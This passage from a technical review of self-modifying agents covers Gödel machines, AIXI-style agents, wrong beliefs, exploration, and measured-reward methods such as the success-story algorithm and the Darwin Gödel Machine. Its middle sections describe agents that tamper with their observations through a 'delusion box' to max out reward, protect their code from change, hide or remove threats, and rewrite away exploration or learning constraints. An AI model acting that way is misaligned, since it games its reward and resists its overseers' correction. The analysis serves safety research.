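A narrower class allows more proofs but is more likely to leave out the real environment. If the battery actually runs flat only one time in ten, the robot's proof is still valid, but the rewrite is harmful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses the condition that the class must contain the true environment, known as a "grain of truth". Under that condition, an agent that updates its weights by the rules of probability eventually predicts correctly.

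The condition is hard to meet when the environment contains similar agents. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so the environments it considers don't include a world with a second AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a version that avoids this problem by considering a wider class of environments. They note that this version still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

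### When a rewrite helps in one environment and hurts in another

Suppose the robot's class contains just two environments, a quiet office and a busy one. A rewrite that sends the robot to other floors gains 10 if the office is quiet and loses 5 if it is busy.

A robot that requires a gain in every environment discards the rewrite. A robot that gives the quiet office probability p calculates an average gain of

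10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

and executes the rewrite if p is above one third. At even odds, the average gain is 2.5.

A robot that requires a gain in every environment in M needs no weights, and every rewrite it executes is an improvement if the real environment is in M. But it would turn down a gain of a million in the quiet office to avoid a loss of 1 in the busy one, however unlikely the busy one was. Averaging accounts for the size and likelihood of gains and losses, but the result depends on weights that may be hard to justify. Here, changing p from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses the decision.

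Schmidhuber also lets the designer replace expected reward with worst-case reward. The agent then compares the lowest total reward it could get by executing the rewrite with the lowest it could get by discarding it. The decision therefore depends on which office is worse to begin with, and the rewrite need not bring a gain in every environment.

| | Quiet office | Busy office | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
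| Quiet office worse at first: discard | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Quiet office worse at first: execute | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Busy office worse at first: discard | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Busy office worse at first: execute | 40 | 15 | 15 |

Although the gain of 10 and the loss of 5 are the same in both cases, the worst-case robot executes the rewrite when the quiet office is worse at first and discards it when the busy office is worse at first.

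A belief can also leave some probability unassigned. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider agents like AIXI, which have some hypotheses that predict only the beginning of a history. Researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance. They calculate expected utility with Choquet integrals, which can assign the missing probability to the worst outcome still possible.

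Suppose the robot gives each office a probability of 0.3 and leaves 0.4 unassigned, and the busy office is worse at first. Discarding is then worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 23, and executing is worth 22.5. The robot discards the rewrite, although at even odds the ordinary average would be higher for executing it (27.5) than for discarding it (25).

### Testing first

The robot may be able to find out which office it is in before it decides. If the two offices are equally likely, a perfect test lets it execute the rewrite only in the quiet office, for an expected gain of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Without the test the expected gain is 2.5, so the test is worth up to 2.5. The test is worth most, about 3.3, when the probability p that the office is quiet is one third, because executing and discarding the rewrite then have the same expected reward. If the robot is already 90% sure that the office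 is quiet, the test is worth only 0.5.

An imperfect test is worth less. At even odds, a test that is right 80% of the time raises the expected gain by 1, to 3.5. A test that is right two thirds of the time is worth nothing. After the result "busy", the chance of a quiet office is still one third, and at that chance discarding the rewrite is no better than executing it.

In a Gödel machine, running the test may require a rewrite. Schmidhuber describes a machine that proves that the information from experiments should increase its reward, then changes its solver to carry them out. If the unchanged program would run the test anyway, discarding the rewrite is worth 5 minus the reward lost by running the test. The machine should wait if that loss is less than 2.5, even though executing the rewrite at once is better than never executing it.

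A robot that requires a gain in every environment won't run the test, because the test would leave it worse off in the busy office. Requiring certainty makes the robot careful about rewrites, but it also prevents the robot from learning which rewrites are good.

Sometimes an agent can't test a rewrite safely, because it can find out what the rewrite does only by making it, and then can't undo it. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* discusses the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent is offered the highest possible utility in exchange for becoming a program that always takes the same default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out that an agent that accepts by mistake would earn very little, since it could no longer act differently. A trial period wouldn't help unless the agent could still change its mind at the end.

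In other cases the agent could recover from a test, but it expects each test to lose it too much reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a survival agent, which receives a reward of 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 otherwise. In one environment, a particular action deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

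Averaging doesn't prevent this. If the robot gives the quiet office a probability of 5%, a perfect test adds 0.5 to its expected reward. If running the test takes away 1, the robot will discard both the test and the rewrite. It may do so for life, even if the office is quiet. Everitt and colleagues also warn that agents that act optimally by their own beliefs may explore too little.

### Environments that respond to the program

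So far, the environment has responded only to what the agent does, as modification independence requires. Everitt and colleagues define this assumption to mean that the agent's belief and utility function must be the same for histories that differ only in the policies the agent chose for itself. They call the assumption "mainly" technical and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

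The main result about realistic agents fails if the environment can reward the agent for its program as well as for its actions. In the chess example, a successor that plays badly after one unlikely reply lowers the expected value by 0.045. Suppose a spectator can read the agent's program and gives a reward of 0.2 for installing this flawed successor. An optimal agent installs it, and then plays badly if the opponent makes that reply. Maximising expected reward therefore no longer guarantees that all the agent's later policies will act optimally.

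The assumption that an agent's computation affects its environment only through its actions can fail even when nobody is watching the agent. If a rewrite doubles a robot's computation, the battery may run down sooner, and the robot will observe a low battery earlier even if it moves exactly as before. A Gödel machine can account for this if its axioms describe how much energy each instruction uses.

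Recent work on language-model agents makes similar assumptions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying model stays fixed. Its main guarantees assume that users' tasks come from a fixed distribution. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on short tasks and 0.3 on long ones, and users send equal numbers of each. Its average score is 0.6, and an update that raises its score on long tasks to 0.5 would raise the average to 0.7. But if users respond to the update by sending nine long tasks for every short one, the average falls to 0.54, even though the agent's score hasn't dropped on either kind of task.

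Cai and colleagues give a correction for such responses, but to use it when deciding whether to release an update, the designer must first know a limit on how much the tasks will change. The example also shows that an update can lower expected reward without making the agent worse, since users may be glad to have help with long tasks.

The environment may also respond to a rewrite because it contains a copy of the agent. In the earlier game, two identical Gödel machines both rewrote themselves to defect and earned 1 each instead of 2. Meulemans and colleagues study agents whose beliefs cover both themselves and their surroundings, so that an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. If q is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, cooperating has an expected reward of 2q and defecting has q + 3(1 − q), so such an agent cooperates when q is above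 3/4. The decision can therefore depend on whether the agent models itself as separate from its environment.

### Control over observations

Modification independence concerns changes to the program, but an agent can also interfere with its inputs. Ring and Orseau define a "delusion box" as any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. At each step, the agent sends a program to the box and an ordinary action to the world beyond it. They consider four agents based on AIXI, which differ mainly in their utility functions.

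A reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to set its reward to 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If the box exists with probability P, using it is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), where r is the expected reward without the box. The agent therefore uses the box if P is above 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower values of P. For a chess agent that earns 0.6 per step by playing properly, this threshold is about 0.71.

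A goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, and the value of success halves with every step the agent takes to reach it. The agent programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps and faking it takes two, the agent uses the box once P is above 1/256. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility for predicting its next observation, makes the box produce predictable observations.

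The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Observations it programmed itself reveal little about the world outside the box, so an optimal knowledge-seeking agent doesn't keep using the box.

Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent the use of the box. Inequality (2) counts reward inputs regardless of their origin, so a machine with suitable axioms could prove that a rewrite that takes over its reward input is worth executing. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a utility function can prevent some of this if it also depends on the agent's actions. For example, it could assign 0 to any history in which the agent reprograms the box, but the designer would have to know in advance which actions reprogram it.

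### Agents that the environment can change

Ring and Orseau then store the agents' code in the environment, which can read and change it. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already receives the highest reward, and can lose it only if something changes its code. In a simplified case, they show that the optimal agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. Such an agent gains no reward from a rewrite that makes it better at its intended task, but a rewrite that makes its code harder to change may be worth executing.

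The goal-seeking agent may first try to secure a safe place to use the box, for instance by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. It may instead pursue its goal in the world if that is safe enough. The prediction-seeking agent also aims to survive, but the box replaces the observations that would warn it of danger. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code because it needs its intelligence to keep learning. Survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, so it continues to investigate the world, though more cautiously.

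Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They argue that it does what its designers specified, but this doesn't mean it does anything useful. They present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems, and some cover only special cases.

When the environment can change the agent's memory, sometimes only random behaviour is optimal, as Orseau and Ring show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012). Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, the environment erases its memory of the choice, and the agent chooses again. It earns a reward only if it opens a different door the second time. An agent that follows a fixed rule opens the same door twice and earns nothing, while one that tosses a coin succeeds half the time.

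Orseau and Ring (2012) write in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a Gödel machine can't predict, even in principle, outside changes to its code, such as engineers installing a more efficient version. They allow one exception, a special procedure by which outsiders propose new code along with a proof that it is better. "In principle" seems too strong, because Schmidhuber's rule for the machine's next state takes the state of the environment as an input, so a designer could write axioms that let the environment alter the program. But unless those axioms also limited the alterations, the machine could prove very little about its own future.

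### When the environment runs the agent

An agent may run on a separate computer even if the environment can change the agent's code. Orseau and Ring's model of space-time embedded intelligence removes this separation by having the environment carry out the agent's computation. The model needs no separate limit on the agent's thinking time, because the agent gets as much computation as the environment provides. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent.

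Let π₁ be the agent's initial program, and let πₜ be the contents, at step t, of the part of the environment that the utility function u takes into account. The value of a history is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜu(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The sum runs over all possible contents πₜ, ρ gives their probabilities, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁). The only choice is which program to run, and the programmers make it. The formula contains no actions for the agent to choose, because the environment computes everything the agent does after the first step.

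Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The initial program is a small square of cells, and utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Other patterns may drift in and destroy it. The designer must find the starting square whose heart survives longest on average. The square may learn, move or rebuild itself, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear.

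In this model, the rule for handling rewrites is part of the initial program, so whether to execute or discard a rewrite is no longer a separate decision. For the robot in the quiet or busy office, at even odds, a program that always discards the rewrite has an expected gain of 0, one that executes it at once has 2.5, and one that first gives up 1 unit of reward for a perfect test has 4. A designer who knew these figures would install the program that tests. If the environment didn't give that program enough time to finish its test, its expected gain would be lower from the start.

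The figures depend on ρ, however, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. No program is best in every environment, because for any reinforcement-learning agent, one can describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter write that the model seems to capture all the problems of being part of one's environment, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. The model shows what a designer would have to calculate, but the designer still has to decide which environments are possible and how likely each one is.

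## How much a wrong belief or an imperfect choice can cost

No real agent has exactly the right probabilities or always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak calculated how much reward an agent that rewrites itself can lose because of such imperfections. They use the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which each action also specifies the next policy, and they assume modification independence. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 an agent can earn at most 100.

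### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek and colleagues give most imperfections a maximum size, ε, but ε measures something different for each. A choice error of 0.01 means the expected total score of the agent's starting policy is at most 0.01 below the best possible. A utility error of 0.01 means the agent misjudges the score of any single step by at most 0.01. A belief error of 0.01 means that, after any history and action, the probability the agent gives to any set of next observations is off by at most one percentage point. An agent with imperfect discounting instead uses a discount factor lower than the correct one.

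| Imperfection | Size | Upper limit on the loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.01 of total reward | 0.01 at the start, 100 after about 917 steps |
| Utility function | 0.01 per step | 2 |
| Belief | 0.01 of probability per step | 99.5 |
| Discounting | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 |

The figure for utility is the easiest to check. Suppose one action is worth 1 per step and another is worth 0.98, but the agent scores both at 0.99. The agent may then always take the worse action, losing 0.02 per step and 2 in total.

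For discounting, compare seven steps of full reward followed by nothing with seven steps of nothing followed by full reward forever. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the first at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, the values are 6.8 and 93.2. (The paper also gives a shorter, approximate formula, but a sign error in its exponent would make the loss here 114 out of 100.)

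The limit for a wrong belief is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

Small prediction errors add up over a sequence of observations. With an error of 0.01 per step, the agent's forecast and the correct one may overlap by only half after 69 steps. Over the whole future, the agent can misjudge a policy's value by up to 49.75. It can lose up to twice that by choosing the wrong policy, because it may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one. With an error of 0.001 per step, the most it can lose this way is about 18.

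The actual losses may be smaller. In the paper's own example, an error of 0.001 reduces the reward by about 16.5 and an error of 0.01 reduces it by about 66. A machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks down, and nothing after that, illustrates the larger error. It has two ways of working and believes that each carries a 1% risk of breakdown per step, but one carries no risk and the other carries 2%. The machine has no reason to prefer the safe way, and if it always uses the other one, it earns about 34 instead of 100.

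The loss is this large because the breakdown is permanent. If a breakdown removed only one step's reward, the loss from the same wrong belief would be about 2.

### Why only imperfect choice gets worse

Suppose an agent's rewrites lead to a loss of δ from step t onwards. Discounting shrinks that loss to γᵗ⁻¹ × δ as measured from step 1. The starting policy may fall short by ε in total, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 100. With a choice error of ε = 0.01, δ can reach about 0.1 after 230 steps, 1 after 460, 10 after 690 and 100 after 917.

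Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit, using the example of an agent that names a new policy at every step. With these figures, its policies earn 1 per step for the first 917 steps and nothing after that. Discounted to the first step, the lost reward totals just under 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in the agent's error postpones the collapse by about 229 steps but does not prevent it.

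The loss depends on time, not on the number of rewrites. A single rewrite at step 1 could install a program that works for 917 steps and then stops. An agent that never rewrites itself could also follow a fixed policy containing the same instruction. The paper rules out such a policy by assuming that an ordinary agent stays within 0.01 of the best at every step, since stopping at step 918 would lose 100. For the self-rewriting agent, only the first policy has to meet that standard. This difference reflects a real danger, because a rewrite can replace the procedure that kept the agent's errors small. But if every successor also had to choose within 0.01 of the best from its own position, the loss would not grow.

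An agent with a wrong belief, utility function or discount factor still chooses perfectly by its own standards. Everitt and colleagues prove (Theorem 16) that its successors do too, so the same limit on the loss applies at every step.

Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification "seems less dangerous" for agents with inaccurate knowledge than for agents that choose imperfectly. This is right about the damage that rewriting adds, but wrong beliefs can still be the larger problem. In the examples above, the agent with the wrong belief loses 66, measured from the first step. The agent that chooses imperfectly loses 0.01 by the same measure, and its remaining loss takes about 875 steps to reach 66. How much the late collapse matters depends on why the agent discounts future reward. Its designers lose almost nothing if they care as little about step 918 as the discount factor implies,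 but the collapse is a disaster if they chose the factor only to keep the calculations manageable.

These results are worst cases, but random errors can also cause large losses. In one constructed environment, an agent whose belief errors of 0.01 are equally likely to be positive or negative still loses about 11. The agent picks the policy that looks best, and a policy often looks best because errors have raised its estimated value.

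The model also lets the agent rewrite itself in any way at any time. Limiting the number of rewrites wouldn't help much, since one bad rewrite is enough to cause the loss, but it could help to prevent the agent from changing certain parts of itself, such as the procedure that chooses between options.

The assumption that errors stay within a small, fixed size is harder to defend. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports that every language model it studied treated a single generated conversation as decisive when testing changes to itself, without allowing for chance variation. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that constraints verified for one version of a system may fail after a revision.

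Checking every rewrite doesn't solve this if the check is too limited. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a series of programs that a checker scores by how many problems they solve within a time limit. Each program scores higher than the one before it but would solve fewer problems than that one if both had unlimited time. In one series, the score rises from 0 to 10 while the number of problems solved with unlimited time falls from 20 to 10.

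The assumption is especially strong for beliefs because it covers every action, including those the agent has never tried. The error in an agent's beliefs about untried actions can easily exceed about 0.0101, and above that point the limit is over 100 and guarantees nothing.

### Beliefs that experience never corrects

Experience usually improves an agent's predictions about the actions it takes, but not about those it never takes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe this problem can be for AIXI, the theoretical agent that gives a weight to every computable environment. Their "dogmatic prior" is a set of starting weights that can tie the agent to almost any computable policy, however poor. It gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives no further reward once the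 agent departs from it.

Suppose the policy is to discard every rewrite, and an agent following it earns 10 out of 100. If the agent's starting weights favour the punishing environment over all the normal ones combined by 20 to 1, it gives punishment a probability of about 95%. Executing a rewrite then has an expected reward of at most 4.8, even if the rewrite would earn the full 100 in every normal environment, so the agent discards it.

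As long as the agent discards rewrites, nothing it observes will change those odds, because the punishing environment behaves exactly like the normal ones. Its forecast of the reward from discarding may be perfectly accurate while its forecast for executing is wrong by up to 95. It would execute a rewrite only if the reward it expected from discarding fell to about 5. Modification independence doesn't prevent this problem, because it rules out an environment that punishes the rewrite itself but not one that punishes the first new action the rewrite leads to.

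The problem also affects agents with narrower classes of environments. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An exception is the class of Markov environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. In this class, an agent that looks far enough ahead eventually does as well as possible.

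A designer would have to choose strange weights to produce such a dogmatic agent, although Leike and Hutter point out that nobody has a satisfactory definition of natural weights. With AIXI's usual weights, which favour simple environments, a threat that takes 20 extra bits to describe lowers the value of a rewrite by at most 0.0001, so the agent would ignore it. A Gödel machine is more vulnerable because evidence can't outweigh an axiom. A single false axiom that no new program ever earns anything would permanently stop it from rewriting itself.

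The standard remedy is to make the agent explore more than seems best given its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were real. At odds of 20 to 1, about one pick in 21 would be a normal environment, so the agent would soon try a promising rewrite. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. If Inq looks only a bounded distance ahead, its expected reward approaches the best still available in any computable environment.

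### Rewriting oneself to stop learning

Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that can rewrite itself may remove this remedy. Suppose an agent believes that its best action earns 0.6 per step and that random actions earn 0.2 on average. It acts at random a tenth of the time, so it expects 0.56 per step, or 56 over 100 steps. A rewrite that removes the random actions would raise this total to 60, so the agent executes it. If an action it thought worthless would have earned 0.9 per step, the agent will never discover this.

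A better calculation of expected reward wouldn't prevent this. The agent already runs any experiment that it expects to increase its total reward, as the robot did when it tested which office it was in. An exploration rule adds experiments that the agent doesn't think are worthwhile, so the agent believes that deleting the rule would be an improvement. The rule is useful only when that belief is wrong. Designers who want the agent to keep exploring therefore have to put the rule where the agent can't rewrite it.

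*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies a similar argument to human feedback. An agent that can change how it learns, or which edits it accepts, may keep performing well in the short term while later corrections have less and less effect on it.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) showed in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent that learns from labelled examples can also stop learning by making itself too flexible. In one of their examples, a learner separates two classes of points with a polynomial. Adding a term never makes the best fit to the existing data worse, so a learner that values fit and flexibility can keep adding terms. Eventually the polynomial can match any data, including noise, so a good fit is no longer evidence about new cases. They proved that a general guarantee of learning survives rewriting only if there is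 a fixed limit on how flexible the agent can make itself.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a rewrite only if it reduces errors on separate test data by a set margin and keeps the learner within a limit fixed in advance. The limit may exclude the best model, and the margin rules out smaller improvements. If the true error rate starts at 30%, cannot fall below 10% within the limit, and must fall by at least two percentage points with each rewrite, the agent can make at most ten rewrites. The agent must also be unable to weaken the two conditions, or it may remove them for the same reason it would remove exploration.

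Like Schmidhuber's machine, the agents in this model need a proof before they rewrite themselves, but they only have to prove an immediate gain, given the evidence they have. The result is therefore a stronger objection to short-sighted versions of Schmidhuber's rule than to the original, which counts reward over the machine's whole life.

### Irreversible rewrites

Exploration is a good remedy only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 expects a total discounted reward of 40 from its current program, and a proposed rewrite will earn either 1 per step or nothing. If the agent can undo a bad rewrite after ten steps, it loses only 3.8 if the rewrite fails, so it should execute the rewrite if the chance of success is above 6%. If the agent can't undo it, the chance has to be above 40%. The lower threshold applies only if the rewrite leaves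 intact the mechanism that detects the failure and restores the old program.

An agent can't use these thresholds if it has no idea of the chances. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a good result. Discarding a rewrite can also be an irreversible mistake, for example when a robot has only one chance to install a patch before a fault destroys it.

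Agents that explore thoroughly will eventually run into such traps. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that, like Inq, approach the best available reward in every computable environment. If such an agent can't secure almost the highest possible reward forever, as they assumed, then every event either happens at some point or becomes permanently out of reach. This includes the agent's own destruction, as well as a rewrite that ruins the agent, if that counts as an event in its history. An agent in a trap still meets its standard of optimality, because the standard compares it only with what is possible from its current position, and nothing better is possible from there.

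Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose a more cautious rule. The agent lists environments, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst environment on the list.

For example, suppose the current program earns 40 in every environment, and there are three possible environments, with probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. A rewrite would earn 60 in the first, 50 in the second and nothing in the third. Its average reward is 55, so an ordinary agent executes the rewrite. With β at 0.95, the cautious agent considers only the first two environments, because their probabilities total 96%. The rewrite earns at least 50 in both, so this agent executes it too. With β at 0.97, the cautious agent must also consider the third environment,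 where the rewrite earns nothing, so it discards the rewrite.

If β is high enough, the agent will very probably never be the first to cause any event of a kind the designers choose to cover, even if they can't describe the particular event in advance. The proof assumes that the real environment is in the class of environments the agent considers. The agent explores very little, much like one with a dogmatic prior, so it sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose an action. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking, but the first rewrite of any new kind would probably have to come from the mentor. Exact calculation is also impractical for large classes of environments.

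Other methods rely on the mentor more directly. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) require the agent's total risk of catastrophe to match the mentor's in the long run, because small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% likely to be safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can avoid this if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn and advice about one situation is nearly right for similar ones.

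In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor. But when situations have many features, their bound on the shortfall improves very slowly with more steps. With ten features, it takes about four million times as many steps to halve the average shortfall the bound allows.

A further difficulty in applying these methods to rewrites is that similar program texts can behave very differently. Changing one character can switch off the proof searcher. The agent would need to measure similarity by what programs do, which is often hard to work out from their text. It would also have to ask the mentor before executing any rewrite that stops it from asking, since the mentor can't correct that mistake afterwards.

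## Judging a rewrite by measured reward

An agent with no proof and no mentor can still try a rewrite, measure the reward that follows, and restore the old program if the reward is poor. This requires no axioms about the environment, but the agent must be able to undo the change. Schmidhuber and colleagues built such learners in the 1990s with the success-story algorithm, and since 2025 several coding agents have used test scores in a similar way.

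### The success-story algorithm

The learner has a single life, and its step count t never resets. Let R(t) be its total reward up to step t. The learner keeps a stack, a list from which it can remove only the newest entry. Before changing its program, it saves the current time, its total reward so far, and the parts of the program it is about to replace as a checkpoint on the stack.

At certain moments, the learner tests its past changes. If the surviving checkpoints date from steps t₁, t₂ and so on, they must satisfy

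R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

The average reward per step since each surviving change must be higher than the average since the change before it. For the first change, it must be higher than the average over the learner's whole life. The algorithm tests the newest checkpoint first. If a checkpoint fails, the algorithm restores the program saved there, deletes the checkpoint and tests the next older one. It stops at the first checkpoint that passes.

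Suppose a learner first rewrites itself at step 400, when its total reward is 160, and does so again at step 800, when the total is 460. By step 1,000 the total is 600.

| Counting from | Steps | Reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of life | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 |
| The first change | 600 | 440 | 0.733 |
| The second change | 200 | 140 | 0.7 |

Since 0.7 is less than 0.733, the algorithm undoes the second change. It then compares 0.733 with 0.6 and keeps the first.

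The test in effect compares the learner's reward per step before and after a change. The learner earned 0.75 per step between the two changes and 0.7 after the second. Its average since the first change, 0.733, is a weighted average of these two rates, so the second change can pass only if the learner earns more than 0.75 per step after it.

A Gödel machine instead compares two futures that start at the same moment, one with the rewrite and one without. The success-story algorithm has no estimate of what the learner would have earned after step 800 without the second change. Suppose the environment became harder then, so that the old program would have earned only 0.6 per step. The algorithm would undo the second change even though it raised reward by 0.1 per step. If the environment had become easier, so that the old program would have earned 0.9, the algorithm would have kept a harmful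 change that lowered this to 0.8.

A period of low reward can also make the algorithm undo older changes that helped. Suppose that after step 1,000 the learner earns only 0.2 per step, whatever it does. By step 2,000, its average reward since the first change has fallen to 0.4, no better than its lifetime average. The algorithm then undoes the first change too, although that change had nearly doubled the learner's reward. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes little sense in "unfriendly" environments, where reward keeps falling regardless of what the learner does.

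The average since a change deliberately includes the reward earned after later changes, because a change to the way the learner learns may bring no reward until a later change builds on it. The Gödel machine's comparison counts later rewrites for the same reason. But the algorithm also credits a change with improvements that would have happened without it. Suppose a learner earns 0.4 per step until step 400, makes a change that reduces this to 0.35, and at step 800 makes an unrelated change that raises it to 0.8. At step 1,000 the average is 0.46 since the start, 0.5 since the first change and 0.8 since the second, so the algorithm keeps the harmful change, although a test at step 700 would have removed it.

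The timing of the tests therefore matters, and the learner can influence it. In one version, the learner's program includes an instruction that delays the next test until a chosen number of further rewards have arrived. The delay allows for rewards that come late, but it can also keep a bad change in place for longer.

Each test relies on a single stretch of experience, but the learner retests the surviving changes each time, so it can still discard any of them later. The averages include the steps that the learner spends on learning and testing, as formula (1) does.

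### Mazes, functions and keys

Schmidhuber and colleagues first combined the algorithm with a program search in a maze of 23 by 23 cells. The search tried short, fast programs first, much as BIOPS does with proofs. Whenever a program reached a goal, the learner raised the probability of that program's instructions. Over 40 rounds, the number of goals the learner had to find rose from four to seven.

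The learner needed 873,000 steps in total with the success-story algorithm and 1,820,000 without it. At the end, 63 changes remained with the algorithm, while the learner that never undid anything had accumulated 996. In another version, the learner forgot what it had learned whenever a new goal appeared. It then needed 1,050,000 steps with the algorithm and 1,670,000 without it, and ended with 61 and 377 changes, respectively.

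The algorithm was most useful when the learner had become too specialised. Once it had found the fifth goal, the learner strongly favoured the program that had worked there, which was a poor starting point for the sixth. After a long time without reward, the algorithm undid some of the recent changes, and the learner then found the sixth goal sooner. The environment had become harder, as in the example above, but here the old changes had become harmful.

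In a second experiment, one of the learner's instructions changed the probabilities of the learner's own instructions, so the learner could modify how it modified itself. It had to compute five functions of increasing difficulty, ending with (x + y − z)⁸. The learner mastered the last function after about 10⁸ trials, while random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. Only about 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications survived. The comparison with random search doesn't isolate the effect of undoing changes, because the learner also benefited from starting with easier functions.

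The most complex task involved two agents in a world of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. Agent A had to find a key and open a door for agent B, which then had to find a second key and open a second door to clear the way to the goal. The agents received a reward only when one of them reached the goal, 5 for that agent and 3 for the other. At first this happened about once every 300,000 cycles. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial across four simulations had become 60 times shorter. Several variants of Q-learning failed to solve the task.

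Each agent's partner was learning too, so neither faced a stable environment. In another experiment, three agents chased one another, with a reward of 1 for a catch and −1 for being caught. Although each agent's task became harder as the others improved, the agents' stacks of surviving changes tended to grow. These results show that before-and-after comparisons can work in changing environments, but they don't measure how many good changes the algorithm discarded.

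### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that provides its prompts, file-editing tools and routine for solving tasks. Since the agent can edit code, it can also edit this program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used test results instead of proofs to guide such edits and kept the language model fixed.

The search starts with one agent and keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, and a reasoning model usually reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent then implements the proposal in a copy of its own code. The resulting child attempts tasks from either SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, or Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Each child gets ten tasks at first, and children that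 perform better get more. On SWE-bench, the leading children attempt 200.

The score doesn't determine whether a child enters the archive. Any child that runs and can still edit code does so, even if it scores far below its parent. The score only affects how often the search picks that child as a parent. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the weight of an agent as

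1 / [(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × (1 + c)]

where s is the share of tasks it solves and c is the number of its children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves 20%. Once it has ten children, it is slightly less likely.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could edit files more precisely and make several attempts at a task before choosing one. The improvements also helped with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which its search had not used. A single run of the search on SWE-bench took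 about two weeks.

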